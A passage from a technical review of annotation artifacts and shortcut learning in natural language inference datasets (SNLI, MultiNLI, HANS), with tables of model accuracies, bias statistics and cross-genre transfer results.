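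"Sleeping" is a good example. In about a quarter of SNLI's training data, Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, counted 1,747 uses of the word, 84% of them in contradictions. A third of all pairs are contradictions, so with natural logarithms

PMI(sleeping, contradiction) = log(0.84 / 0.333) ≈ 0.92.

The maximum is log 3, about 1.10, for a word that occurs only with one label.

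A word that occurs only once also reaches this maximum, because all its uses have the same label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. A word that occurs once, in a contradiction, is then treated as having 101 contradictions out of 301 uses, or 34%, and its PMI falls almost to zero. "Sleeping" has enough real uses to stay at 77% even on the smaller sample.

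No single clue affects many pairs. "Sleeping" appears in only 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, and most of the other top words are rarer. When Proebsting and Poliak limited a Naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words, it barely beat always guessing the most frequent label on SNLI, but it reached 64% with the full vocabulary. The high hypothesis-only score therefore comes from many clues, most of them weak, and removing the few words in the table above would hardly change it.

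### Easy and hard test pairs

These results concern the data and do not show whether models that see both sentences use the clues. To find out, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard pairs, which it had not. They then trained three leading models on complete pairs and scored them on each part.

| Model | All test pairs | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
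|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

ESIM loses 21 points on the hard pairs. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues and that researchers had overestimated how well the models recognise entailment.

ESIM's 71.3% accuracy on the hard pairs is still far above chance. FastText gets every hard pair wrong by definition, so most of ESIM's success on them must come from comparing the hypothesis with the premise. Misleading clues are especially common among the hard pairs, because a pair whose clues point to the wrong label almost always counts as hard. If a hypothesis had no clues at all, fastText would still get its label right by chance about a third of the time, and the pair would count as easy. ESIM's accuracy on pairs with no clues therefore probably lies between 71.3% and 92.6%.

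Liu and colleagues selected test pairs whose strong clues all suggest a wrong label. In one pair, the premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis calls him "a gentleman with no chest hair" who "wrangles his way" through it. The correct label is entailment, but in the training data "no" usually signals contradiction and "his way" usually signals neutral. ESIM scored 68.2% on pairs like this and 97.7% on pairs whose strong clues all suggested the right label. RoBERTa scored 75.8% and 98.9%. On the hard pairs from Gururangan and colleagues, RoBERTa scored 82.7%, against 91.7% on the full test set.

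Tests that remove or swap the premise give more direct evidence that models use the clues. Tsuchiya trained a recurrent network on complete SNLI pairs, then tested it with every word of the premises replaced by a symbol for an unknown word. The network still labelled 54.1% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues instead gave each test hypothesis the premise of another pair. The accuracy of a model that relied only on comparing the sentences should have fallen to about 33%. ESIM's accuracy fell from 88% to 40.5%, and that of a simpler network that summarises each sentence separately fell from 70% to 50%. Both models used the clues, but the simpler one depended on them much more.

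### Why deleting the easy pairs does not solve the problem

Deleting the easy pairs and training on the hard ones removes some clues but can create others, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. Suppose researchers delete every contradiction whose hypothesis contains "no". A classifier can then learn that a hypothesis with "no" is either entailed or neutral.

Tan and colleagues tried to avoid this by repeatedly deleting the pair whose label was easiest to predict from the hypothesis, updating the classifier that made the prediction after each deletion. After they had deleted 20% of the training pairs, a hypothesis-only model trained on the rest scored 56% on the unchanged test set, down from 64%. Deleting the same number of pairs at random reduced the score to 59%, so selecting the pairs lowered it by only three more points. ESIM's accuracy on complete pairs fell from 88% to 85%.

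Deletion also removes good examples, such as pairs in which the caption mentions a dog and the hypothesis mentions an animal, from which a model can learn that a dog is an animal. Gururangan and colleagues stress that the clues do not make any individual pair wrong. The problem is that the dataset contains too many true sentences about animals and too few false or undecided ones. The researchers suggest balancing words like "animal" across the labels instead of removing them.

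This reply is correct about the pairs, but the clue is still unreliable. The inference from "dog" to "animal" holds only when the premise mentions a dog. A classifier that has learned only that "animal" signals entailment would also label "An animal is asleep" as entailed by a caption about a man on a bicycle.

Poliak and colleagues distinguish clues that reflect knowledge of the world from accidents of the data. In one of their ten datasets, many hypotheses state whether a participant in an event was sentient. Without reading the premise, their classifier correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", because experts are people and campaigns are not. They consider this defensible as language understanding, though not very interesting as a test of inference. Few of SNLI's strong clues can be defended this way. For example, the word "tall" suggests that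 a hypothesis is neutral, although a person's height doesn't make statements about them uncertain.

### When a correlation counts as spurious

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. They call a task a competency problem if, for every single feature *x*ᵢ, such as the presence of a particular word, the probability *p*(*y* | *x*ᵢ) is the same for every label *y*. Only combinations of features then give information about the label.

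Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. It usually indicates praise, so a system built to sort real reviews should use it. But a competent reader judges the whole sentence, because "amazing" can be sarcastic or follow a "not". A dataset in which the word almost always accompanies praise cannot test whether a system can judge the whole sentence too. Whether a correlation is a fault therefore depends on the dataset's purpose, and SNLI was meant to evaluate how well systems represent meaning.

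Natural collections of sentence pairs would probably not meet this condition either, because a vague statement is true in more situations than a detailed one. In almost any such collection, "someone is outside" would be an entailment more often than "a tall man is winning". By the reasoning Gardner and colleagues apply to film reviews, this correlation between vagueness and entailment is useful for prediction, but a test of understanding should still remove it. A good test set, on their view, therefore has to differ from a natural sample of language.

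They also model how human habits produce clues. Imagine a task with two equally common labels and a word that is equally common under both. A person draws examples from this balanced pool but rejects a fraction *r* of those in which the word occurs with the second label. For every example of the word with the first label, 1 − *r* examples with the second label remain. The first label's share of the word's uses becomes

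1 / (1 + (1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

With no rejection the share is one half, and with complete rejection it is 1. By the same reasoning, if there are three labels and writers reject the other two equally often, the share is 1 / (3 − 2*r*). For "sleeping" to reach 84%, writers would have to reject about 90% of the entailed and neutral hypotheses containing the word. Gardner and colleagues do not claim that anyone works this way; the model describes the result of a preference. Because the formula does not include the number of examples, collecting more data in the same way leaves the share unchanged.

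In fact, more data makes the skew easier to detect. For a word that occurs *n* times, a fraction *p̂* of them with a given label, Gardner and colleagues calculate

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* ),

where *p*₀ is one third for SNLI. This is how many standard errors the word is from having no relation to the label. After a correction for testing about 28,000 different words, a value of about 5 is significant. "Sleeping" scores about 45 on Proebsting and Poliak's counts. The phrase "in the" occurs 33,127 times in Román Jaimes's counts, with 42% of its uses in contradictions. Its PMI is only 0.23, but its *z* is about 33. The test treats every use as independent, which exaggerates these values when one worker repeats a phrase.

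Gardner and colleagues found many more skewed words by this measure than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The strongest for the neutral label were "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose. To test whether a model had learned such subtle clues, they gave single words to ALBERT, an encoder model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* with the 50 lowest. The model assigned the label a higher probability for the high-*z* words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They acknowledge that a one-word input is unnatural and may not show how the model treats the word in a sentence.

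### Habits of individual writers

Some skews may come from one person's favourite phrases. Gardner and colleagues expect these to average out as more people write examples, as long as their habits differ. Skews would remain where all the writers share a habit, for instance because they read the same instructions.

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested for clues specific to individual workers in MultiNLI and two question-answering datasets, but not in SNLI. When they gave BERT an identifier for the worker who had written each example, its MultiNLI accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. They also trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers from their text. BERT recognised them well in the question-answering datasets but poorly in MultiNLI.

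Geva and colleagues then tested BERT on examples by workers who had written none of its training examples. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions written by only 84 workers, accuracy was lower than on a random split for all five groups of new writers, by up to 23 points. On MultiNLI, accuracy for new writers ranged from 4.6 points lower than on a random split to 2.5 points higher. Adding some of a new writer's examples to the training data barely changed the MultiNLI scores, so they attribute most of the variation to some workers writing harder examples than others.

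Personal habits thus explain little of what models learn from MultiNLI. Its hypotheses still contain plenty of clues, so most of these must come from habits that many of its writers share. The same is probably true of SNLI, which had several times as many writers. Geva and colleagues recommend using different workers for the training and test sets. This would help with a dataset like OpenBookQA, but it would do little about clues such as "nobody" or "sleeping", because new workers would write them too.

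### Language models given the same instructions

Proebsting and Poliak replaced the crowd workers with GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b. They gave each model SNLI's instructions, with a small change to the output format, and had it write hypotheses for a third of the training captions. They then trained BERT as a hypothesis-only classifier on each collection. The table's accuracies for the individual writers come from an earlier paper on the same experiment, *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024). The table also shows how often the two researchers agreed with the intended label when they checked 300 pairs from each collection by hand.

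| Who wrote the hypotheses | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Labels the researchers agreed with |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI's crowd workers | 72% | 92.7% |
| Mistral 7b | 86% | 83.7% |
| Llama-2 70b | 91% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | 96% | 94.3% |

GPT-4's labels were the most accurate, but its hypotheses were also the easiest to classify without the premise, so checking the labels would not have revealed the problem. The main cause is repetition. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, over a fifth of them. A Naive Bayes classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's hypotheses.

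The language models' hypotheses contained clues similar to those in the workers'. GPT-4 used "outdoors" 8,182 times, 97% of them in entailments, and it too wrote contradictions about sleeping people and cats. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on the crowd workers' sentences scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on the workers' own. Several of the clues, including "There", "catch" and "couch", occur in the instructions' example about the dogs. This suggests that the example shaped the workers' sentences as well, although language models are known to copy from their prompts. The models had also been trained on human writing, possibly including SNLI itself, but Proebsting and Poliak found little word overlap between the models' hypotheses and the workers' for the same captions, which rules out simple copying of the corpus.

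Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated part of this with newer models, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The models wrote hypotheses for recent Wikipedia sentences, following MultiNLI's instructions and using some of its training pairs as examples. Fourteen volunteers labelled the pairs without seeing the intended labels, and the researchers kept only those on which everyone agreed with the intended label. A hypothesis-only classifier scored 65.5% on the 168 remaining pairs, compared with 54.3% on MultiNLI itself. Using newer models and checking the labels carefully did not remove the clues, though the models may have imitated some of them from the examples.

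Different instructions helped much more. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis told the same two models to avoid the best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions, the classifier scored only 41.9%. With 148 pairs, the margin of error is about eight points, so this score is barely distinguishable from guessing. They then removed all the nouns from both sets and had eight other language models label the remaining text. All eight kept more of their above-chance accuracy on the pairs in MultiNLI's style than on the pairs written to avoid clues. When the researchers instead removed function words such as "not", that advantage reversed.

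## How training turns frequent patterns into shortcuts

Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its average error over all the training pairs, and a rule that is right nine times in ten reduces that average greatly. Some such rules rely on single words in the hypothesis, while others compare the two sentences crudely, for instance by checking whether they share the same words. A rule that predicts the labels well in the training data but differs from the intended task is called a shortcut.

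### Why a rule that is usually right wins

McCoy and colleagues counted how often one such rule holds in MultiNLI's 392,702 training pairs. The rule is that a premise entails any hypothesis whose words all occur in it. It applies to 2,419 pairs, of which 2,158 are entailments, so it is right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, such as "I don't care" followed by "I care". A second crude rule, that a dropped negation means contradiction, would explain those. Neither rule explains the remaining 128 pairs, which are about one in 3,000 training pairs.

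The usual measure of error for one pair is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Imagine a model that can detect only whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. It does best by giving entailment a probability of 89% whenever they do. Each entailment in the training data then pushes the model's score for entailment up in proportion to 1 − 0.89, and each exception pushes it down in proportion to 0.89. Using unrounded probabilities, the totals are

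2,158 × 0.108 ≈ 233 upwards and 261 × 0.892 ≈ 233 downwards.

The opposing updates cancel out, so the model stops changing unless it learns to use another feature, such as word order, to separate the exceptions from the rest. Doing so gains little, because getting all 261 exceptions wrong lowers training accuracy by only 0.07 points.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the choice between a simple and a complex rule as a trade-off measured in bits. In their theory, a learner picks the rule *p* with the lowest value of

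*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*).

Here *L*(*p*) is the length of the rule's description, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D*(*p*) is the average cost per example of the rule's imperfect predictions. The complex rule wins once *N* exceeds

(*L*(complex) − *L*(simple)) / (*D*(simple) − *D*(complex)).

The overlap rule leaves about half a bit of uncertainty about whether a pair it applies to is an entailment. Removing that uncertainty for all 2,419 pairs would save about 1,200 bits, equivalent to 150 characters of plain text. If these pairs were the only reason to learn English grammar, the theory predicts that a learner would learn it only if doing so added less than 1,200 bits to the description. Grammar also helps with other pairs, and a pretrained model that already represents it has less to add, so the overlap rule's actual advantage is smaller. Marty and colleagues tested the theory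 on images of handwritten digits, not language. As they increased the amount of training data, networks changed which features they relied on in the order the theory predicts.

On this account, collecting more pairs in the same way can eventually make a better rule preferable to a shortcut. The shortcut would still be right 89% of the time, but its total number of mistakes would grow, while the better rule would remain just as complex to describe.

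### What the exceptions can teach

Pairs that follow the overlap rule could also teach grammar. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge" because of how the passive works. But once a model labels this pair correctly from the shared words, little error remains, so the gradient, the signal that determines how training changes each weight, is small. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this effect.

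*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network that sorts points on a plane into two classes. At first the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, and the network learned to use only the horizontal position. Training for longer did not change this. The paper also proves a result for a simplified network with two interacting features, the first stronger than the second:

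d*z*₂ / d(*s*₁²) < 0,

where *s*₁ is the strength of the first feature and *z*₂ is the trained network's response to the second. The stronger the first feature is, the less the network learns from the second.

In the example with the points, the easy feature classifies everything correctly. The overlap rule has exceptions, and these continue to produce a strong signal, as Chou and Hoang (2026) found in small artificial tasks in *When Data Imbalance Helps*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind BERT, to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even. In 90% of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. By the end of training, the exceptions produced a gradient roughly 9 to 17 times as large as the other examples did. One-layer models still almost always remained stuck on the shortcut, but 23 of the 30 runs with a larger two-layer model at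 some point labelled every exception in a separate test set correctly.

So a few exceptions can overturn a shortcut if the model has enough capacity. But one in ten of Chou and Hoang's training examples was an exception, and their models went through the data 15,000 times. In MultiNLI, only about one training pair in 1,500 breaks the overlap rule, and fine-tuning BERT usually takes about three passes.

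### HANS and its three rules

McCoy and colleagues suspected that models would learn three related rules, each a special case of the one before.

| Rule | What the premise supposedly entails | Pair where the rule works | Pair where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | any sentence made of its words | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
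| Subsequence | any unbroken stretch of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
| Constituent | any complete grammatical unit in it | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

In MultiNLI's training data, 1,274 examples support the subsequence rule and 72 contradict it. For the constituent rule, the counts are 1,004 and 58. Each rule is right in about 95% of the examples where it applies.

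McCoy and colleagues built HANS to test whether models had learned these rules. For each rule, they wrote five sentence templates where the rule gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, so a model cannot reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd. Where a template depends on a verb taking a particular construction, they used only verbs that appear in that construction at least 50 times in MultiNLI's training data.

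They tested ESIM, BERT, DAM and SPINN, all trained on MultiNLI. DAM matches words between the two sentences but has no information about word order, while SPINN combines words according to a grammatical analysis of each sentence. All four models scored between 93% and 100% on the pairs where the rules work. The table shows their accuracy on the pairs where the rules fail, for which guessing would score 50%.

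| Model | MultiNLI test set | Word overlap fails | Subsequence fails | Constituent fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 72% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT's scores varied widely between templates. It scored 50% on clauses after words like "if" and "unless", but 0% on sentences that swap subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" followed by "The lawyer called the judge".

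### Models trained on SNLI

The overlap rule is even more reliable in SNLI. Gururangan and colleagues' figures imply that it is right about 96% of the time when a hypothesis uses only words from the premise.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) tested SNLI-trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger encoder than the BERT model above, on HANS. Averaged over five training runs, its scores on examples where the rules fail were 88.4% for word overlap, 28.2% for subsequence and 21.7% for constituent. It had largely overcome the broadest rule, word overlap, but still followed the two narrower ones most of the time. With only a random third of SNLI as training data, the scores fell to 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%. This is consistent with the idea that a larger sample provides more exceptions to learn from.

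In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (2018), Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues had already found signs of the overlap rule in a model trained on SNLI. The model, InferSent, is a recurrent network that summarises each sentence separately, and scored 84.8% on SNLI's test set. They tested it on comparisons generated from templates, where the answer depends on word order. The examples below share the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man".

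| Type of pair | Entailed hypothesis | Contradicted hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same words | The woman is more cheerful than the man. | The man is more cheerful than the woman. | 50% |
| "Less" for "more" | The man is less cheerful than the woman. | The woman is less cheerful than the man. | 50% |
| "Not" added | The man is not more cheerful than the woman. | The woman is not more cheerful than the man. | 45% |

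A model that ignores word order cannot score above 50% on any of these types. InferSent classified most of the same-word pairs as entailments and most of the others as contradictions.

Both habits fit statistics from SNLI. Of the 1,000 pairs that share the most words, only 8.5% are contradictions. Contradictions make up 61% of pairs containing words with opposite meanings and 58% of pairs containing a negation. But among SNLI pairs with high overlap, which most resemble the test sentences, only 29% of those with opposites are contradictions, so the evidence for that habit is weaker than it looks.

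Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, tested models' knowledge of individual words. They took premises from SNLI's training set and made each hypothesis by replacing one word or short phrase, for instance changing a saxophone to an electric guitar. Every new word occurs in SNLI's training data. Crowd workers checked the labels under SNLI's convention that both sentences describe the same event, and the researchers estimated human accuracy at 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI. Models trained on SNLI did much worse on these pairs than on SNLI's test set. ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, a network that encodes each sentence separately from 86.0% to 62.2%, and DAM from 84.7% to 51.9%. *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018) reports about 65% on these pairs for two more SNLI-trained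 models.

Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would have scored higher than every one of these models. The two sentences in each pair differ by only one word, so the overlap rule suggests entailment, and the models often gave that answer. Entailment is correct when the new word is a synonym, and ESIM scored 99.7% on those pairs. Glockner and colleagues attribute this score to the shared words, not to knowledge of synonyms.

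ESIM's accuracy on the contradictions depended on how often the same two words were contrasted in training. It scored 40.2% when no contradiction in SNLI had the first word in the premise and the second in the hypothesis, 70.6% when one to four did, and 98.5% when a hundred or more did. It therefore did well on colours (96%), which are common in captions, and badly on planets (3%). ESIM seems to have learned exceptions to the overlap rule here largely one word pair at a time.

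### Data or architecture

A model may fail on HANS because it cannot represent the grammar involved or because its training data rarely required it to. To separate these explanations, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's training data, increasing its size by about 8%. BERT and ESIM then scored 100%, to the nearest point, on all three kinds of exception, and their MultiNLI accuracy rose by 0.3 points. The main obstacle for these two models was therefore the original data. DAM reached only 26% on the exceptions to word overlap, because it has no access to word order.

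Dasgupta and colleagues got a similar result with SNLI. They retrained InferSent from scratch on SNLI plus 40,000 comparison pairs, and it scored over 99% on new comparisons without losing accuracy on SNLI. But when they trained the finished SNLI model further on comparisons alone, its SNLI accuracy fell from 85% to 56%.

The added pairs came from the same templates as the test pairs, so a model could have learned the templates without learning any general grammar. McCoy and colleagues checked this by leaving some templates out of the added data. BERT's accuracy on sentences like "Probably the artists saw the authors", which does not entail "The artists saw the authors", still rose from 8% to 84%. But the added data included passive premises only in non-entailment pairs. BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with passive premises fell from 100% to 0%, probably because it had learned a new shortcut,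 that a passive premise always means non-entailment.

They also tested BERT on lexical-overlap comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues, which use different words and constructions from HANS. On pairs that were not entailments, training on HANS-like examples raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. Some of what BERT learned therefore generalised, but not well to longer sentences.

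Architecture still mattered. SPINN learned from the same MultiNLI pairs as ESIM but scored 11% on exceptions to the constituent rule, against ESIM's 1%, probably because it receives the grammatical structure as input. BERT already had relevant knowledge from pretraining, since earlier work had shown that it does well at matching verbs with their subjects, yet it scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that training on MultiNLI had not taught BERT how to apply this knowledge to inference.

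McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) showed in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* that data and architecture together do not fully determine what a model learns. They fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the training pairs and the random starting weights of the classifier on top. The runs scored almost the same on MultiNLI but very differently on HANS.

| Test | Lowest of 100 runs | Mean | Highest |
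|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI development set | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, word overlap fails | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| HANS, subsequence fails | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent fails | 3% | 13% | 24% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |

They suggest that many different settings of the weights fit MultiNLI about equally well, and that chance decides which one training reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. The runs that did relatively well on the word-overlap exceptions and the runs that failed lay in separate low-error regions of the space of possible weights. Scores on MultiNLI's own development set did not distinguish the two groups. A researcher who trained one model and tested it on HANS could therefore have reached very different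 conclusions depending on the random seed. None of the 100 runs reliably handled the swapped sentences, so choosing the best seed would not have solved the problem.

Le Bras and colleagues' SNLI results also varied between runs. On the exceptions to word overlap, the standard deviation across five runs fell from 14.7 points with a third of the corpus to 2.2 with all of it, but for the constituent rule it rose from 2.9 to 7.1.

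### Whether HANS is a fair test

Few people write sentences like "The senators paid in the office danced", so a low score on HANS might partly reflect unfamiliar grammar. Joshi, Pan and He tested this in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), using pairs from MultiNLI's development set in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. On the non-entailment pairs, BERT scored 82.5%, compared with 12.9% on the non-entailment part of HANS. RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% and 56.2%. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as passives, and that researchers should not attribute the whole drop to word overlap.

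They also argue that a model should use word overlap to some extent. If "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis usually destroys the entailment. In their terms, overlap has a high probability of necessity, meaning that changing it would probably change the label. It has a lower probability of sufficiency, because adding overlap to a pair does not guarantee entailment, and a model makes mistakes when it treats overlap as sufficient. Gardner and colleagues' stricter standard, under which no single feature should predict the label, does not distinguish between necessity and sufficiency.

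However, the MultiNLI pairs are probably too easy a test of that mistake. Up to a fifth of the hypothesis words can be new, and one new word may reveal the label. Even among MultiNLI training pairs with complete overlap, a dropped negation accounts for half of the exceptions. A model can label many such pairs correctly without identifying who did what to whom.

Almost all the models' errors on HANS were non-entailed pairs labelled as entailments, a pattern that unfamiliar grammar alone also does not explain. If unfamiliar grammar were the only problem, the models should have made mistakes on entailments too, but all four of McCoy and colleagues' models got nearly all of those right. Crowd workers' errors were more evenly spread, with 75% accuracy on entailments and 77% on the other pairs. Their overall accuracy was 76%, compared with 92% on MultiNLI in an earlier study. Three linguists averaged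 97% on HANS. The most likely explanation is that the models relied on word overlap when they could not use the grammar.

The same failure occurs in sentences that people wrote without a template. In one MultiNLI pair, a man leaves his mare Whitebelly behind and borrows another horse, Gray Cloud, from his uncle. The hypothesis switches the horses' names, so it contradicts the premise, but all 100 BERT runs got it wrong.

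## Transfer to fiction, government reports and magazine prose

Template sentences can expose a shortcut, but they do not show how much it lowers accuracy on ordinary prose. MultiNLI provides better evidence of this because it differs from SNLI mainly in the source of its premises. Models that label 86% to 90% of SNLI's test pairs correctly score between 56% and 76% on MultiNLI.

### Ten sources, one procedure

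Williams and colleagues took nine of their ten genres from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of American speech and writing, and compiled the fiction themselves.

| Genre | Source | Words per premise | In the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | eight works written between 1912 and 2010 | 14.4 | yes |
| Government | reports, speeches, letters and press releases from government websites | 24.4 | yes |
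| Slate | articles on popular culture in *Slate* magazine, 1996–2000 | 21.4 | yes |
| Telephone | transcribed calls, 1990–1991 | 25.9 | yes |
| Travel | Berlitz travel guides, early 2000s | 24.9 | yes |
| 9/11 | report of the commission on the 2001 attacks | 20.6 | no |
| Face-to-face | conversations from around Charlotte, North Carolina, early 2000s | 18.1 | no |
| Letters | fundraising letters for non-profit organisations | 20.0 | no |
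| Oxford University Press | five non-fiction works on the textile industry and child development | 25.7 | no |
| Verbatim | a quarterly magazine about language for general readers, 1990–1996 | 28.3 | no |

Each of the five training genres supplies about 77,000 to 83,000 training pairs, and all ten have 2,000 development and 2,000 test pairs.

The sources closest to newspapers are the *Slate* articles and the 9/11 Commission report, which narrates real events but appeared almost three years after them. The fiction is mostly genre fiction, including crime, westerns, science fiction and fantasy, by writers such as Agatha Christie and Isaac Asimov. Williams and colleagues needed works that were free to distribute, which limited their choice. Results on this fiction may not hold for literary novels.

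Workers wrote hypotheses as they had for SNLI, but there was no photo, so the instructions for non-fiction referred to "the situation or event in the line". The five versions of the instructions, each with its own examples, covered written non-fiction, speech, fiction, letters and the 9/11 report.

In one pair from *Slate*, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The label is neutral, although one annotator chose entailment. A reader has to know that lacto-vegetarians eat dairy and notice that the premise gives no reason for the diet, steps that captions rarely require.

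### How far accuracy falls

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI and tested them on MultiNLI's matched development set. They also trained the same six models on MultiNLI, so it is possible to split each drop into two parts. Let *A*(S→M) be the accuracy of a model trained on SNLI and tested on MultiNLI, and so on. Then

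*A*(S→S) − *A*(S→M) = [*A*(S→S) − *A*(M→M)] + [*A*(M→M) − *A*(S→M)].

The first bracket is the gap that remains when the model has training data that matches each test set, which suggests how much harder the MultiNLI text is. The second is the drop in performance from training on SNLI instead of MultiNLI.

| Model | S→S | S→M | M→M | Drop in points | From harder text | From the wrong training data |
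|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 86.1% | 55.7% | 73.1% | 30.4 | 13.0 | 17.4 |
| HBMP | 86.6% | 56.3% | 73.2% | 30.3 | 13.4 | 16.9 |
| ESIM | 88.0% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 28.8 | 11.2 | 17.6 |
| KIM | 88.6% | 61.7% | 77.3% | 26.9 | 11.3 | 15.6 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 88.6% | 64.2% | 80.2% | 24.4 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| BERT | 90.4% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 14.9 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

BiLSTM and HBMP are recurrent networks that summarise each sentence separately. KIM compares the two sentences as ESIM does and also uses WordNet, a database of relations between words. ELMo is a pretrained language model that supplies ESIM with representations of words in context.

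Training on data from the wrong domain accounts for 56% to 66% of each model's drop. BERT's drop is about half the size of ESIM's, both in the part due to training data and in the remainder.

KIM did best on Glockner and colleagues' one-word substitutions, where information about how words relate was useful. On MultiNLI it beats ESIM by only 2.5 points, so a lack of WordNet-style knowledge is probably a small part of the problem.

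*Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation* (Stacey and Rei, 2023) reports almost the same result for BERT, which scored 90.6% on SNLI and 75.0% on both the matched and mismatched genres.

### What the split assumes

The split accounts for how well each training set matches the test text but not for its size, and SNLI has about 40% more training pairs than MultiNLI. With as many pairs as SNLI, MultiNLI might have produced better models, which would move some points from "harder text" to "wrong training data".

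A classifier given only the hypothesis scores 67% on SNLI but about 54% on MultiNLI, so MultiNLI hypotheses contain fewer clues to the label. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from having fewer clues rather than from harder text. The text does not seem to be harder for people, since annotators agreed about equally often in both datasets.

A model trained on MultiNLI may also benefit from familiar characters and settings in the matched fiction pairs, because their sentences, though different from those in the training pairs, come from the same eight works. The mismatched genres avoid this problem because neither training set includes them. On those genres, Stacey and Rei's BERT scored 84.6% after training on MultiNLI and 75.0% after training on SNLI. The total drop from SNLI is 15.6 points, with 6.0 due to harder text and 9.6 due to the wrong training data. Familiarity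 with particular sources therefore cannot explain why MultiNLI is the better training set.

The same workers wrote hypotheses for all ten genres, so their habits could help a MultiNLI-trained model even on the genres withheld from training. The habits a model learns from SNLI could mislead it on MultiNLI. For example, SNLI hypotheses about sleeping people are mostly contradictions, but in MultiNLI's fiction genre, the premise "He turned and saw Jon sleeping in his half-tent" entails the hypothesis "He saw Jon was asleep".

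### From MultiNLI back to captions

When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained models on MultiNLI and tested them on SNLI, BERT scored 80.4%, ESIM 66.4% and BiLSTM 63.8%. ESIM with ELMo scored 69.1%, close to the 68.7% that Moosavi, Utama and colleagues (2019) report in *Improving Generalization by Incorporating Coverage in Natural Language Inference*.

BERT trained on MultiNLI scores 80.4% on SNLI, 3.6 points below its score on MultiNLI, whereas BERT trained on SNLI falls by 14.9 points when tested on MultiNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude from this asymmetry that training on several genres helps, but the two drops are not comparable because SNLI is the easier test. The 3.6-point drop combines a gain of 6.4 points from SNLI's easier pairs with a loss of 10.0 points from training on MultiNLI instead of SNLI.

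It is fairer to compare the two versions of each model on the same test pairs.

| Model | On MultiNLI, points lost by training on SNLI | On SNLI, points lost by training on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| ESIM | 17.6 | 21.6 |
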